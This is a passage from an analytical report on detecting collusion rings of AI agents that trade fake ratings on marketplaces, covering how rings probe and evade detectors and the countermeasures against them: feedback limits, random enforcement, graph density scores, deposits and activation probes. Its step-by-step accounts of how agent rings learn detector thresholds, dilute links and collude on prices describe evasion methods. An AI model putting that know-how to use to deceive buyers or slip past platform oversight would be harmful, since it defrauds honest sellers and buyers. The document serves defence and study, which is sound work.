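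Running trials in parallel saves time but not money. If each of 40 trials needs twenty agents for 14 days, the ring pays for 11,200 agent-days however it schedules them. Each agent-day may cost little. Ren and colleagues ran their experiments on eight graphics processors, with paid access to the larger models. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn against inferring the cost of a complete campaign from the low price of generating text. For a rating ring, accounts with a believable history may well cost more than the models that run them.

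Differing interests among members are another obstacle, at least when the agents have different owners. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied agents that set prices for competing sellers. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could learn to keep prices high by matching each other's restraint. Two agents instructed to value long-term profit raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was only 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, because that agent gained from undercutting its rival and had little fear of later retaliation. It was 7% when one agent had less data on past prices than the other, since an agent that can't see cheating can't credibly threaten to punish it.

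Group size also affected prices, though not linearly. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one left the increase almost unchanged at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. A mix of models in a ring therefore doesn't indicate that the collusion will break down.

These results apply only loosely to rating rings, whose members can make explicit agreements and check public ratings to see who has kept them. But independent owners would still have to decide who runs the trials. Suppose a trial has a 50% chance of costing the agent that runs it an account worth $200, and the lesson is worth $20 to each of the twenty members. The ring would gain $400 for an expected loss of $100. But the owner of the agent that runs the trial would lose $100 on average and gain only $20, and so would rather let somebody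 else do it. The members could agree to compensate one another, but they would have to negotiate the payments and trust each other's reports. A single operator who owns all twenty agents can start the trial at once because there is nobody to negotiate with.

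## Limiting what each trial teaches the ring

A marketplace can't stop a ring from copying a lesson to all its agents, but it can control how much the ring learns from each trial and how long it waits for the result. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on anti-abuse work at Google to advise operators to keep feedback minimal, delay it as much as possible and limit how often anyone can test the system. Each measure also burdens honest users.

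### Scores and verdicts

Suppose a linear detector compares a weighted total of 35 measurements with a threshold. If the marketplace shows every account its total and the threshold, the ring can solve for all 35 weights using 35 suitably varied trials, which it can run in one round.

If the marketplace reveals only whether an account passed, the ring has to search for the limit on each measurement. Halving the range each time takes about seven trials per measurement, or 245 for all 35 measurements. The search needs at least seven rounds because each step depends on the result of the one before. At one round a month, withholding the score lengthens the search from one month to seven. The ring could still finish in one round by testing 127 evenly spaced values of every measurement at once, but that would take 4,445 trials.

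An honest seller who is close to the limit also gets no warning and so no chance to change course. The measure fails if the score leaks another way, for instance through a search position that moves as soon as the score changes. A ring may also be able to practise elsewhere. Bursztein describes underground services that let attackers test malicious files against all antivirus software before using them. If a marketplace runs a close copy of a published detector, a ring can practise against the published version without using any trials on the marketplace.

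### Delayed action and silent discounting

A marketplace can delay acting on a flag, or collect flags and act on all of them on one date. If a ring needs four rounds of trials, each depending on the result of the last, it can finish in about four days when the marketplace acts daily, but needs about four months when it acts monthly. A ring that knows the date can post its first trial just before it and save most of a month, so the operator should vary the date.

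Acting in batches can also hide which behaviour caused a deletion. If an account changed its habits three times during the month, its owner can't tell which habit the detector flagged. But a ring with plenty of accounts can give each one a single fixed habit, so that each batch of deletions shows which habits were flagged. Batching then does little more than delay what the ring learns.

The delay also gives the ring more time to profit from the fraud. Suppose its fake ratings divert $100 of work a day from honest sellers. Over the four rounds, honest sellers lose about $400 under daily action and $12,000 under monthly action. Stein and colleagues point out that a fake account's value to an attacker builds up over its lifetime, so catching it early reduces how much the attacker can sensibly invest in accounts.

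Discounting removes most of this conflict. The marketplace leaves the suspect ratings in place but gives them no weight in search rankings, which stops the harm without a ban. It deletes the accounts later or not at all. Discounting also better protects sellers who didn't arrange the fraud. Bursztein reports many cases in which attackers added fake engagement to legitimate content, to cover their tracks or to get an innocent user penalised. If a rival buys fake ratings for a seller's products, she loses only the effect of those ratings on her ranking.

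A ring can still notice that it is getting less work. Suppose each of the twenty translators wins two jobs a week while the fake ratings count and one job a week afterwards. The ring expects 40 jobs a week and gets 20. If jobs arrive independently, the weekly total has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so the shortfall is more than three standard deviations and the ring will notice it within a week. A single account would need 20 weeks to show an equally clear drop, so testing a different remedy on each account takes months. If the ring tests one remedy on all twenty accounts together, it gets an answer in a week but learns about only that remedy.

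The Instagram services that missed a one-day delay were not making even this simple comparison.

The displayed average is harder to handle. If it drops as soon as the marketplace discounts a rating, the ring learns within minutes that the rating was detected. But leaving fake ratings in the average shows buyers a number the marketplace knows is false. As a compromise, the marketplace could correct the search ranking immediately and update everyone's displayed average once a month. Buyers who rely on the average would then be misled for up to a month, and honest sellers would wait up to a month for new ratings to count toward theirs.

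Silent discounting does the most damage when the detector is wrong, because an honest seller loses work without knowing why and can't appeal a decision she hasn't been told about.

### Random enforcement

An operator can also act on only a random subset of the accounts that the detector flags. The ring then learns little from one account's survival, since the detector may still have flagged it. If the operator acts on a share q of flagged accounts, a flagged behaviour survives m independent trials with probability (1 − q)^m. To keep the risk of mistaking it for a safe behaviour below 5%, the ring has to repeat the trial until (1 − q)^m falls below 0.05. The table applies this to a ring that wants to test 40 behaviours, needs at least four rounds and gets its results once a month.

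| Share of flagged accounts acted on | Repeats per behaviour | Trials for 40 behaviours | Search time, 40 trials at once | Search time, 140 trials at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 40 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 5 | 200 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 20% | 14 | 560 | 14 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 29 | 1,160 | 29 months | 9 months |

If the operator acts on only one flagged account in five, the ring needs 14 times as many accounts for its search. The search also takes more than three times as long, unless the ring can run 140 trials at once, in which case it takes no longer than before. The ring still has to pay for 560 accounts, and an operator is much more likely to notice 140 unusual new accounts in a month than ten.

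The ring can stop repeating a behaviour as soon as it loses one account, so in that respect these figures overstate how many repeats it needs. But they also leave out false alarms. Because a real detector flags some honest behaviour, the ring needs extra repeats to tell which behaviours are safe.

Parallel repeats help a ring only if each gets its own random draw. If the operator makes one draw for a whole group of linked accounts and keeps it for three months, all 14 copies get the same result and the ring learns no more from them than from one. But a ring with a lucky draw then goes unpunished for those three months.

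Varying the threshold works similarly. The operator of a reciprocity detector could set a new random limit for each group, between 30% and 50% of ratings returned. A ring that returns 40% would pass about half the time. To pass every time, it has to stay below 30%, so it gives up more of the ratings it wanted. But once the ring has found the bottom of the range, it can stay below it and the randomness no longer affects it.

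Randomness also means that people who behave alike can be treated differently. Of two honest pairs of firms that each return 40% of their ratings, one may lose those ratings while the other keeps them. The operator can soften this by applying the most lenient limit, 50%, to anyone who appeals. Rings would then appeal too, so an appeal should require evidence that honest sellers have and rings lack, such as records of finished jobs. The operator should never randomly act against accounts that the detector classifies as honest. That would confuse the ring further, but only by punishing people the marketplace has no reason to suspect.

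Discounting is again necessary for every flagged account that the operator does not act on. Without it, acting on one account in five would let four fifths of the fraud continue.

### Caps on probing

A cap limits how many trials one party can run, for instance by allowing each funding source to open only five seller accounts a month. A ring that needs 40 trials would then need eight months. The cap is stronger if the operator treats accounts that share a funder, a network address or a means of payment as one party. The operator can also look for signs of a search, such as a series of new accounts from one source that each behave slightly differently near the detector's limit.

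The cap fails when the ring can cheaply pose as many parties. With eight unconnected funding sources, it can run all 40 trials in the first month. Stein and colleagues list evading per-account rate limits as one of the three main reasons attackers created fake Facebook accounts. Bursztein names widespread rate limiting as a major reason for the active black market in accounts and network addresses. A cap therefore raises the ring's costs only by the market price of each extra identity.

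Puzzles meant to stop software offer even less protection. Stein and colleagues describe malware called Koobface that showed Facebook's puzzles to the owner of the infected computer and warned that the machine would shut down unless the owner solved them. It solved about as many as people normally do. On a marketplace for AI agents, such puzzles would also shut out the customers, because they are software too.

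Caps affect honest users unevenly. A limit of five accounts a month doesn't affect a person selling one service, but a company deploying fifty agents for fifty clients will reach it on the first day. The operator can exempt the company after checking its identity, which takes time and staff. Linking accounts by funder also groups together unrelated customers of the same payment service.

### A detector held in reserve

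All these measures slow the ring's learning about a detector whose flags lead to visible action. An operator can also run a second detector that uses different signals and never triggers visible action. It records which accounts it would have flagged, and staff compare those records with the active detector's. The ring can't learn to evade the second detector by trial and error, because nothing the ring does produces a visible response from it.

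Comparing the two detectors' flags can reveal adaptation before victims complain. Suppose the reserve detector flags 100 accounts in January and the active one flags 90 of the same accounts. In June the reserve detector again flags 100, but the active one flags only 40 of them. The most likely explanation is that rings have learned to avoid triggering the active detector while keeping the habits that the reserve detector picks up. Staff would have to examine some of the other 60 accounts to make sure, because the reserve detector could also be raising more false alarms.

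Bursztein recommends almost the same set-up, called a dark launch, but as a check against poisoned training data. The operator runs a new detector alongside the old one on the same traffic and compares their results before letting the new one act. This takes little extra work if the operator already records the necessary measurements.

While the second detector stays in reserve, its false alarms harm nobody, but the operator knowingly leaves some fraud in place. In the June example, the operator suspects 60 accounts and does nothing about them. It can't quietly discount their ratings, because a ring that tracks its jobs would gradually learn what the reserve detector flags. The ring would also learn this if staff used the reserve list to choose which accounts to investigate and then ban. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how much damage would justify switching the reserve detector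 on, and have another one ready to replace it.

A reserve detector is useless if it relies on much the same signals as the active one. A ring that changes its timing to escape one synchrony detector will probably escape the other too, so the two detectors' records will still agree even though both have missed the ring.

### When secrecy reduces accuracy

Revealing less about a detector does not always make it work better, although most of these measures assume that it does. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the example of a bank that decides on loans, but the argument applies to any rule that people try to satisfy.

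Suppose applicants with a credit score of 650 or more repay their loans, and every applicant can raise their score by up to 50 points through tricks such as opening extra credit cards. A bank that expects this sets its limit at 700. If the limit is public, everyone at 650 or above reaches 700 and gets a loan, and nobody below 650 can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now the bank keeps its limit of 700 secret, and applicants guess 690. Those between 650 and 690 raise their scores to 690. Those between 690 and 700 think they have already qualified and do nothing. The bank refuses all of them, so a ten-point error makes it lose every good customer between 650 and 700. If applicants guess 710 instead, the bank loses only those between 650 and 660, who think the limit is beyond their reach and give up.

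Ghalme and colleagues call the loss of accuracy the price of opacity. In their notation, f is the owner's rule, f̂ is the users' guess at it, h(x) is the correct decision about user x, and Δ(x) is what x looks like after making the changes that seem worthwhile under the guess. The error rate is the probability that h(x) differs from f(Δ(x)), written err(f, f̂). The price is then

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

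where the second term is the error rate when users know the rule. The price is positive when secrecy makes the owner's decisions worse. They prove that this must happen if the share of users whose outcome depends on secrecy is more than twice the rule's error rate under full transparency.

Ghalme and colleagues also prove that any user whose outcome changes fails under the secret rule but would have passed under a public one. In this model, keeping a collusion detector secret can therefore add flags but not remove them. Added flags on colluding accounts lower the miss rate, while those on honest accounts raise the false-alarm rate. The price of opacity is the number of added flags on honest accounts minus the number on colluding accounts, as a share of all accounts. It can be negative, as in an example they constructed where secrecy made the owner's decisions more accurate.

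One test used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and six measurements that applicants could change, such as the number of credit inquiries. Simulated applicants learned the rule from examples of earlier decisions. When they had seen only a few examples, keeping the rule secret lowered the owner's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, secrecy still lowered it by about 4 points. The test measured accuracy against the site's own credit grades, not against whether borrowers repaid.

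Secrecy mainly hurt qualified people with little information. When applicants had few examples, about half of the qualified ones failed under the secret rule but would have passed under a public one. Ghalme and colleagues also used Prosper's social network to let each user learn from friends and friends of friends. One user would have got a loan without changing her application, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she changed it and lost the loan.

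Keeping the detection rule secret creates a serious problem for a marketplace, because members of a ring can share what they learn and an honest newcomer has fewer connections. Twenty colluding agents can pool their results and keep improving their guess at the rule, while an honest seller relies on rumours. Over time, secrecy would protect the marketplace less and less against the ring while continuing to harm the seller.

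However, opacity harms honest users only if they have to do something to satisfy the rule. In the loan example, the bank set its limit so high that good customers had to act to reach it. If a detector passes ordinary sellers who have never thought about it, they don't need to guess how it works. A marketplace can reduce the harm by publishing the conduct it expects, for example that users may rate only after a job is finished, and keeping secret how it measures violations.

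Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar result for an owner who updates the rule repeatedly. Users arrive one at a time and, if the current rule is hidden, respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. In other cases the factor is the largest number of behaviours that users can disguise as the same one.

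The second factor arises because accounts may disguise themselves under a hidden rule even when they have no way to pass. The owner then has to learn from a disguise that many different accounts could have adopted. Under a public rule, an account that cannot pass doesn't change, so the owner sees its real behaviour.

These are worst cases, and their assumptions don't fit a rating ring well. They assume that the owner learns after every decision whether it was correct, which a marketplace rarely does, and that users know all the past rules, as college applicants may know last year's cut-off scores. The proof also covers only detectors without randomness. Neither study measures how long a ring takes to find a way past the detector, so neither contradicts the calculations for delay and random enforcement. They do undermine the assumption that a secret rule is automatically more accurate.

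### The duty to give reasons in the European Union

EU law also limits secrecy. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires every service that stores users' content to give reasons when it restricts that content as illegal or contrary to its terms. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement of reasons includes the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and the facts and circumstances behind the decision.

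Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reprints Article 17, which lists restrictions that include removing or demoting content, stopping payments and suspending accounts. The service must give the user the reasons for a restriction by the date it takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. A registry that identifies an agent only by its blockchain address may not have those details.

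A marketplace that waits before acting hasn't restricted anything yet, so delay alone doesn't seem to trigger the duty. It's less clear whether silently discounting ratings does. In the official text from the Council of the European Union, restriction of visibility includes demotion in rankings and shadow banning, in which a service blocks users without their knowledge. The text doesn't mention leaving a visible rating out of an average, but if that pushes the seller's listing down the search results, the seller could argue that the marketplace has demoted it.

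Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the official text describes as content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, in particular with bots or fake accounts. A large ring that sells praise fits this description well, so a marketplace could discount its ratings without telling the ring. The exception may not cover smaller rings, since the text doesn't define how much content counts as high volume. Using bots also doesn't show manipulation on a marketplace that invites AI agents to trade.

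The exception also depends on the detector being right. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 sellers, 100 of whom collude, and its detector misses 15% of colluding sellers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It would flag 85 colluding sellers and 99 honest ones. If the marketplace relied on the exception for all 184, it would withhold reasons from 99 sellers whose ratings were not deceptive. It would be safer to use the exception only where further evidence confirms the ring, and to give reasons to every other flagged seller.

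The regulation also requires online platforms to let users complain about a decision for at least six months after they learn of it. If the platform uses automated means to review complaints, a human must also be involved. Users can also go to an independent dispute body or a court. Very small companies are exempt from the complaints system but must still give reasons for their decisions, and many young agent marketplaces may be small enough to qualify.

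Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public, machine-readable database. A ring could study it to learn which grounds a marketplace cites most often. The database leaves out personal data and the restricted content, so matching a statement to a particular trial would be difficult. But if a free-text explanation named an exact threshold, anyone could read it.

### Reasons without scores

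Honest raters have a strong claim to an explanation. A seller who loses her ratings may lose her income, and she can't correct a mistake without knowing what the marketplace thinks she did. Successful appeals also help the operator by showing where the detector goes wrong. In the example above, more than half of the flagged sellers were honest, and without appeals the marketplace might never have found out.

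Defenders are right to object that every explanation also gives the ring feedback, but an explanation doesn't have to include a score. A marketplace could tell a seller that it has stopped counting 19 ratings because she and the raters exchanged them without any recorded jobs. This states the restriction, the grounds and the facts without revealing the total, the threshold or the weights. The items the European Commission lists don't include a score either.

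A statement that identifies the problem habit saves the ring a round of testing, so with monthly action the search takes about three months instead of four. An exact score could remove most of the remaining rounds.

The appeal need not reveal anything more. The seller can point to payments and delivered work, and the reviewer can check them against the marketplace's records without discussing the detector. The twenty translators have 380 ratings but no finished jobs to support them. They could easily invent documents, but they would have to pay one another through the marketplace to create matching payment records.

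## Choosing signals that a ring cannot cheaply change

Once a ring knows what a detector measures, the detector stays useful only if the ring would lose something by changing that behaviour. Wording is very easy to change, because a language model can rewrite a review in seconds. Timing is a little harder, since a ring that spreads its ratings over a month has to wait a month for all of them to count. But a ring can't stop endorsing its members or its client without giving up its purpose, and it needs accounts to make those endorsements.

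In Tian and Rizoiu's simulation of influence accounts, links between accounts were a much more robust signal than wording. BERT, a language model that judged accounts by their text, had an F1 score of 0.88 on new accounts from campaigns it had trained on. Against the agents with the SD start, which had learned to evade detection, its score fell to 0.26, which is worse than guessing. The score of a detector that linked accounts with similar behaviour fell only from 0.89 to 0.59. The comparison probably favours the second detector, because the agents had trained only against detectors that read one account at a time.

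A group may also lack a habit unrelated to its purpose even when it isn't trying to hide. Tian and Rizoiu's static detector, with its threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, caught 90% of the accounts in one Russian archive, from a campaign it had trained on. It caught only 42% in an archive from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, whose accounts mostly wrote their own posts and rarely retweeted.

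### The endorsements a ring needs

Suppose each of the twenty translators needs eight endorsements from inside the ring to reach the top of the search results. The ring then has 20 × 8 = 160 of its 380 possible internal links, or 42%. If each translator also rated a hundred outside agents as camouflage, only 7% of its ratings would go to the ring, and a detector that checked accounts one by one might not flag it. But the outside ratings wouldn't remove any internal links, so the ring would still have 42% of the possible total.

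By adding members, the ring can lower the share of possible links between its accounts that actually exist. If 200 accounts each receive eight endorsements from inside the ring, they have 1,600 of 39,800 possible links, or 4%. That is still far above the roughly 0.1% expected in a marketplace of 10,000 agents that each rate ten others at random. To match that rate with eight endorsements per member, the ring would need about 8,000 accounts. The price of an account therefore limits how far a ring can lower this share.

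Density alone is still a poor measure of suspicion. Two honest firms that have rated each other once have a density of 100%, because both possible links exist. A useful detector also has to consider the size of the group, and find the group without checking every possible set of accounts.

### FRAUDAR's score

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, developed a score that meets both requirements. It treats raters and targets as separate sets, so each translator appears twice, once as a rater and once as a target. The score of a group S is

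g(S) = f(S) / |S|

where |S| is the number of entries in the group and f(S) is the total weight of the links inside it, plus any suspicion the operator already attaches to individual accounts. If every link has a weight of 1, the twenty translators score 160/40 = 4.

FRAUDAR starts with the whole marketplace and removes one entry at a time until none remain, always choosing the entry whose removal leaves the remaining group with the highest score. It then returns the highest-scoring group from any step. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group scores at least half as high as the best possible one. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links, so the method works on large platforms.

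The ring of 200 also scores 4, because it has 1,600 links and 400 entries. Adding members therefore doesn't lower FRAUDAR's score if every member still receives eight endorsements. Extra accounts lower it only if they give ratings and receive none. If 160 such accounts each rated one translator, and the translators stopped rating each other, the score would drop to 160/180, or about 0.9, but the ring would be paying for 160 accounts that win no work.

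A translator who rates outsiders as camouflage doesn't lower the ring's score, as long as a link's weight depends only on how many ratings its target has received. The links inside the ring and their weights stay the same. If the weight depended on how many ratings the rater gives, a translator could shrink it by rating hundreds of outsiders.

Hooi and colleagues recommend weighting each rating by 1/log(d + 5), where d is the number of ratings the target has received. A rating for a translator with eight ratings then gets a weight of 0.39, while one for an agent with 1,000 ratings gets 0.14. The lower weight makes honest crowds around popular agents look less suspicious, so a ring of obscure accounts stands out more.

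### What FRAUDAR's bound promises

Hooi and colleagues also derive the largest number of fake links a ring can have without FRAUDAR being certain to detect it:

2(m + n) × g × log(m/λ + 5)

Here m is the number of raters in the ring, n is the number of targets, g is the score of the group that FRAUDAR returns, and λ is the minimum share of each target's ratings that comes from the ring. If the translators get at least half their ratings from one another and g is 0.5, the limit is about 152 links. The ring has 160, so the guarantee applies. If g rises to 1 because honest teams rate each other heavily, the limit doubles to about 305 links and the guarantee no longer covers the ring.

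The proof assumes that the ring knows the whole graph and how the detector works, so publishing the method doesn't weaken the proof. On data from the travel site TripAdvisor, a ring with 50 accounts and between 100 and 1,000 products had to use fewer than 2% of its possible links to avoid being detected with certainty, which is less than one fake review per product on average. The limit was looser on the other three datasets, and loosest on Amazon's.

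The bound does not guarantee that FRAUDAR will catch a ring that is sparser than the densest honest groups. It also gives weaker protection against a seller who adds a few bought ratings to hundreds of real ones, although that seller gains less from them. The group FRAUDAR returns may include honest accounts, so staff still have to check its members.

In a test that resembles the ring of 200, Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake users and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews. FRAUDAR's F1 score was above 0.95, with or without camouflage, once at least 4% of the possible links between fake users and fake products existed. At 4%, each fake product has eight fake reviews, the same as the number of endorsements each member of the diluted ring has.

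But honest users in that sample had written only about 1.2 reviews each, which made the fake group easy to detect. The marketplace where every agent rates ten others has 100,000 links and 20,000 entries, so it scores 5 as a whole, while the ring scores only 4. With the recommended weights, the marketplace still scores higher, at about 1.8 compared with about 1.6 for the ring. FRAUDAR would miss the ring, even though the ring's links are about 400 times denser than the background. An operator should also use a measure of density.

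FRAUDAR also found fraud that nobody had planted in a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows. It flagged 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. Hooi and colleagues checked a random sample of accounts by hand without knowing which ones FRAUDAR had flagged. They labelled 57% of the flagged followers and 40% of the flagged accounts they followed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers. Some of the other flagged accounts may have been honest. Most of the flagged accounts were still on Twitter seven years later, so their owners had faced little pressure to change.

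Including timing can make such a score harder to evade. *HoloScope* (2017) combines the density of links with sudden spikes in activity. A ring can avoid a spike by spreading out its ratings, but at one a day the translators would need more than five months to exchange all 160.

### Shared reviewers on Amazon

Brokers who sell Amazon reviews draw on a limited pool of recruits, so their clients' products share reviewers. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared about 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook with 2,714 competing products, linking two products whenever the same person had reviewed both. Products with bought reviews formed tight clusters, while honest products had few reviewers in common because they drew them from millions of customers.

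For each product, the researchers measured how many reviewers it shared with others, how central it was in the network, and how often its neighbours also shared reviewers with each other. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with other kinds of information. The table reports AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random product with bought reviews above a random comparison product. The error rates are for products, not accounts.

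| Information used | AUC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 0.890 | 20% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 25% | 14% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 44% | 7% |
| Images | 0.592 | 66% | 21% |
| All of them | 0.932 | 17% | 12% |

The network was only slightly more accurate than the metadata, but sellers would find it harder to change, which is the stronger reason to use it. He and colleagues argue that a seller can ask reviewers for different wording or timing, but can't easily find reviewers who don't also work for other sellers. That seems right for human recruits, though the researchers did not test it on sellers trying to evade the method. Part of the clustering may also come from the sample, because the researchers found the products in a small number of Facebook groups. A false-alarm rate of 12% to 16% would be too high for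 automatic bans, but acceptable for choosing which products staff should check.

Platforms may not have a list of known fraudulent products to train on, so He and colleagues also sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without using labels. Two clusters with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the likely buyers of fake reviews. However, the researchers identified those likely buyers with their own classifier, which used the same network measures as the clustering, so some agreement between the two was inevitable.

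Outsiders can find such patterns too. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) used only public data and identified 92.2% of the recruited reviewers who had been independently observed. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products that brokers had advertised in Facebook groups. The other 13 may be false alarms or campaigns that nobody had observed. The 92.2% doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method would flag.

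A method that works on public data can help regulators and journalists check a platform, but it also lets a ring privately test its own accounts. The method therefore has to rely on fresh reviewers being hard to find. Human brokers find them slowly because they ask new recruits to complete several orders before trusting them. A ring of AI agents doesn't need recruits, and if its operator can open a new account for every rating, no two products need to share a reviewer and the network signal disappears.

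The signal is also weak when products are new. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, note that a new product has few reviews and its part of the network looks like a small star, with the product in the middle. Their detector, designed partly for this problem, classified up to 89.8% of cases correctly on Amazon data and 88.3% on data from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Much of the feedback on ERC-8004 has the same star shape, since 92% of the agents with any rating in November 2026 had exactly one rater. A detector based on shared reviewers would have little evidence to use there.

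### When pursuing the goal exposes the accounts

Some behaviour helps a group succeed without being essential to its purpose. In the experiments by Tian and Rizoiu, a frozen detector's performance rose from 0.73 to 0.92 as simulated influence accounts were trained only to attract engagement. The paper doesn't name the measure behind these figures, but it attributes the rise to the agents learning to retweet quickly and with strong emotion, a pattern the detector had already learned from the archived campaigns. From the engagement start, for example, the agent came to retweet about once a minute, while the control, which kept the archived habits, retweeted about once every ten minutes.

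The effect depended on how the agent started. Tian and Rizoiu compared each agent with the control on survival and engagement. Survival is an estimate of how often an account avoids being flagged by the same static detector. A separate model predicted engagement, measured in reactions per post.

| Start | Trained only to evade: survival | Trained only for engagement: survival | Trained for both: survival | Trained for both: extra engagement, compared with evasion only |
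|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | +17 points | −11 points | +5 points | About 5 |
| Engagement | +25 points | +2 points | +13 points | About 21 |
| SD | +32 points | −5 points | +29 points | About 11 |

Agents from the engagement start survived slightly more often after training only for engagement, which doesn't fit well with the claim that such training makes agents easier to catch. When agents trained for both goals, those from the clone and engagement starts each lost 12 points of the survival they had gained from evasion training. Those from the SD start lost only three, and their predicted engagement still rose.

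Before the contest, the SD agent had practised against another static detector. When it trained only to evade, it waited longer between posts and retweeted less than the control, much like an ordinary user. Seeking an audience doesn't require rapid retweeting, so an agent can learn to do without it. If a defender relies on a conflict between success and evasion, a re-attack test should reward the adversary for both, because an adversary trained only to evade might get past the detector by giving up what a real ring wants.

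The conflict is stronger for a rating ring that needs endorsements from its own members. It can change the wording and timing of the eight endorsements, but it can't drop them because its purpose is to get them.

### What an extra account costs

If accounts are cheap, a ring can buy enough to dilute its links. In 2013, merchants sold Twitter accounts for a median of 4 cents each. That price is old and comes from another platform, so a marketplace should find out what its own accounts sell for by buying some, as researchers did with Twitter.

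Suppose, as before, that the ring's fake ratings divert $100 of work a day, and that a larger ring diverts no more. The table shows how long the ring would take to recover the cost of growing from 20 accounts to 200 or 8,000. Only the first price comes from an actual market.

| Price per account | Cost of growing to 200 | Time to recover it | Cost of growing to 8,000 | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
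| 4 cents | $7.20 | Under two hours | $319 | About three days |
| $5 | $900 | 9 days | $39,900 | About 13 months |
| $50 | $9,000 | 90 days | $399,000 | About 11 years |

A density threshold gives almost no protection when accounts cost 4 cents each. If they cost $50, a ring profits from growing to 200 accounts only if it can keep operating at that size for three months. A detector and a high account price therefore reinforce each other, because the detector forces the ring to add accounts to lower its density, and the price makes adding them expensive.

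### Purchases, age, deposits and identity checks

An operator can make it harder for a ring to adapt by requiring something scarce before an account's ratings count. The main options affect AI agents and honest users differently.

| Requirement | Do AI agents make it cheaper to meet? | Whom it excludes or burdens |
|---|---|---|
| A paid job before each rating | Yes, because software can act as both buyer and seller, and the work may cost almost nothing to produce | Users of free services, and buyers who paid elsewhere |
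| A minimum account age | Partly, because agents can keep many accounts active while they age, but can't shorten the wait | New honest buyers and sellers |
| A refundable deposit | Not directly, because the ring still needs the money | People and small firms with little cash |
| An identity check | Probably, where forged images are enough, but less so where the operator checks an official register | People without suitable documents, and those with good reasons to stay anonymous |

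Requiring a purchase deters fake reviews less than it seems to, because the seller recovers much of the money. Sherry He and colleagues found that most Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews refunded the reviewer for the full price of the product, the sales tax and the PayPal fee, and some added a commission. The seller had already received the price through Amazon, minus Amazon's charges, so the main losses were the product, those charges and the extra payments. Overgoor and colleagues estimate that, in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase showed strong signs of coordinated recruitment.

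Agents that sell digital services can do this more cheaply, since they have no goods to make or ship. Suppose the marketplace charges a 10% fee and counts a rating only after a job worth at least $50. The translators can pay one another in a circle, deliver blank files and lose only the $5 fee on each rating. The 160 endorsements would cost $800, which the ring would recover in eight days. Counting only ratings from buyers who also spend money outside the ring would make this more expensive, but it would also exclude ratings from honest new buyers.

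An account age requirement slows a ring more after a mass deletion than during normal operation. If ratings count only after 90 days and the ring loses three accounts a month, it can replace its losses by keeping nine spare accounts. If the marketplace deletes all twenty members at once, nine spares are too few, and the ring needs up to three months to rebuild fully. In the model of adaptation time, the age requirement sets a minimum for the final term, unless the ring has a large reserve.

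Requiring a deposit for each member makes a larger ring more expensive to run. With a deposit of $200, a ring of 20 ties up $4,000 and a ring of 200 ties up $40,000. If the marketplace has a 20% chance each month of catching any given member and keeps the deposit when it does, the smaller ring loses an average of $800 a month and the larger one $8,000. The fraud diverts about $3,000 a month, so only the smaller ring makes a profit. Growing to 200 members pays off only if it lowers each member's monthly risk below 2%, which would bring the larger ring's average loss below $800 a month.

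Deposits also make false alarms more expensive. If the detector flags 1% of 10,000 honest sellers and each loses a $200 deposit, the marketplace wrongly takes $20,000. It should hold the money until any appeal is over, and it shouldn't profit from the deposits it keeps, because that would give it a reason to flag more accounts.

Identity checks can limit how many accounts one person controls, but some people will lend their identity. On Facebook, about a million users gave collusion rings access to their accounts in exchange for likes. A check that confirms only that each account has a real owner would have passed most of them. For AI agents, the operator also has to decide how many one person or company may own. A limit of five would hinder a ring of twenty translators, but also an honest firm with fifty clients. The operator could allow more agents per owner but treat them all as one rater,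 so that extra agents don't give their owner more influence over ratings.

### Detecting collusion inside the agents

A platform that runs the agents' models on its own computers can also look at their activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that score one agent's activations for signs of collusion, and combined the scores of all the agents to judge whether some were colluding.

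Combining the scores is difficult because the platform doesn't know which agents belong to the ring. Twenty agents can form 2²⁰ − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. The platform can find the group whose collusion would best explain the scores and compare that explanation with the assumption that nobody is colluding, or it can average over all the groups. Which works better depends on the size of the ring and the strength of each member's signal. A simple average over all twenty agents can hide one very strong signal, while a rule that uses only the highest score may miss ten agents with weak signals.

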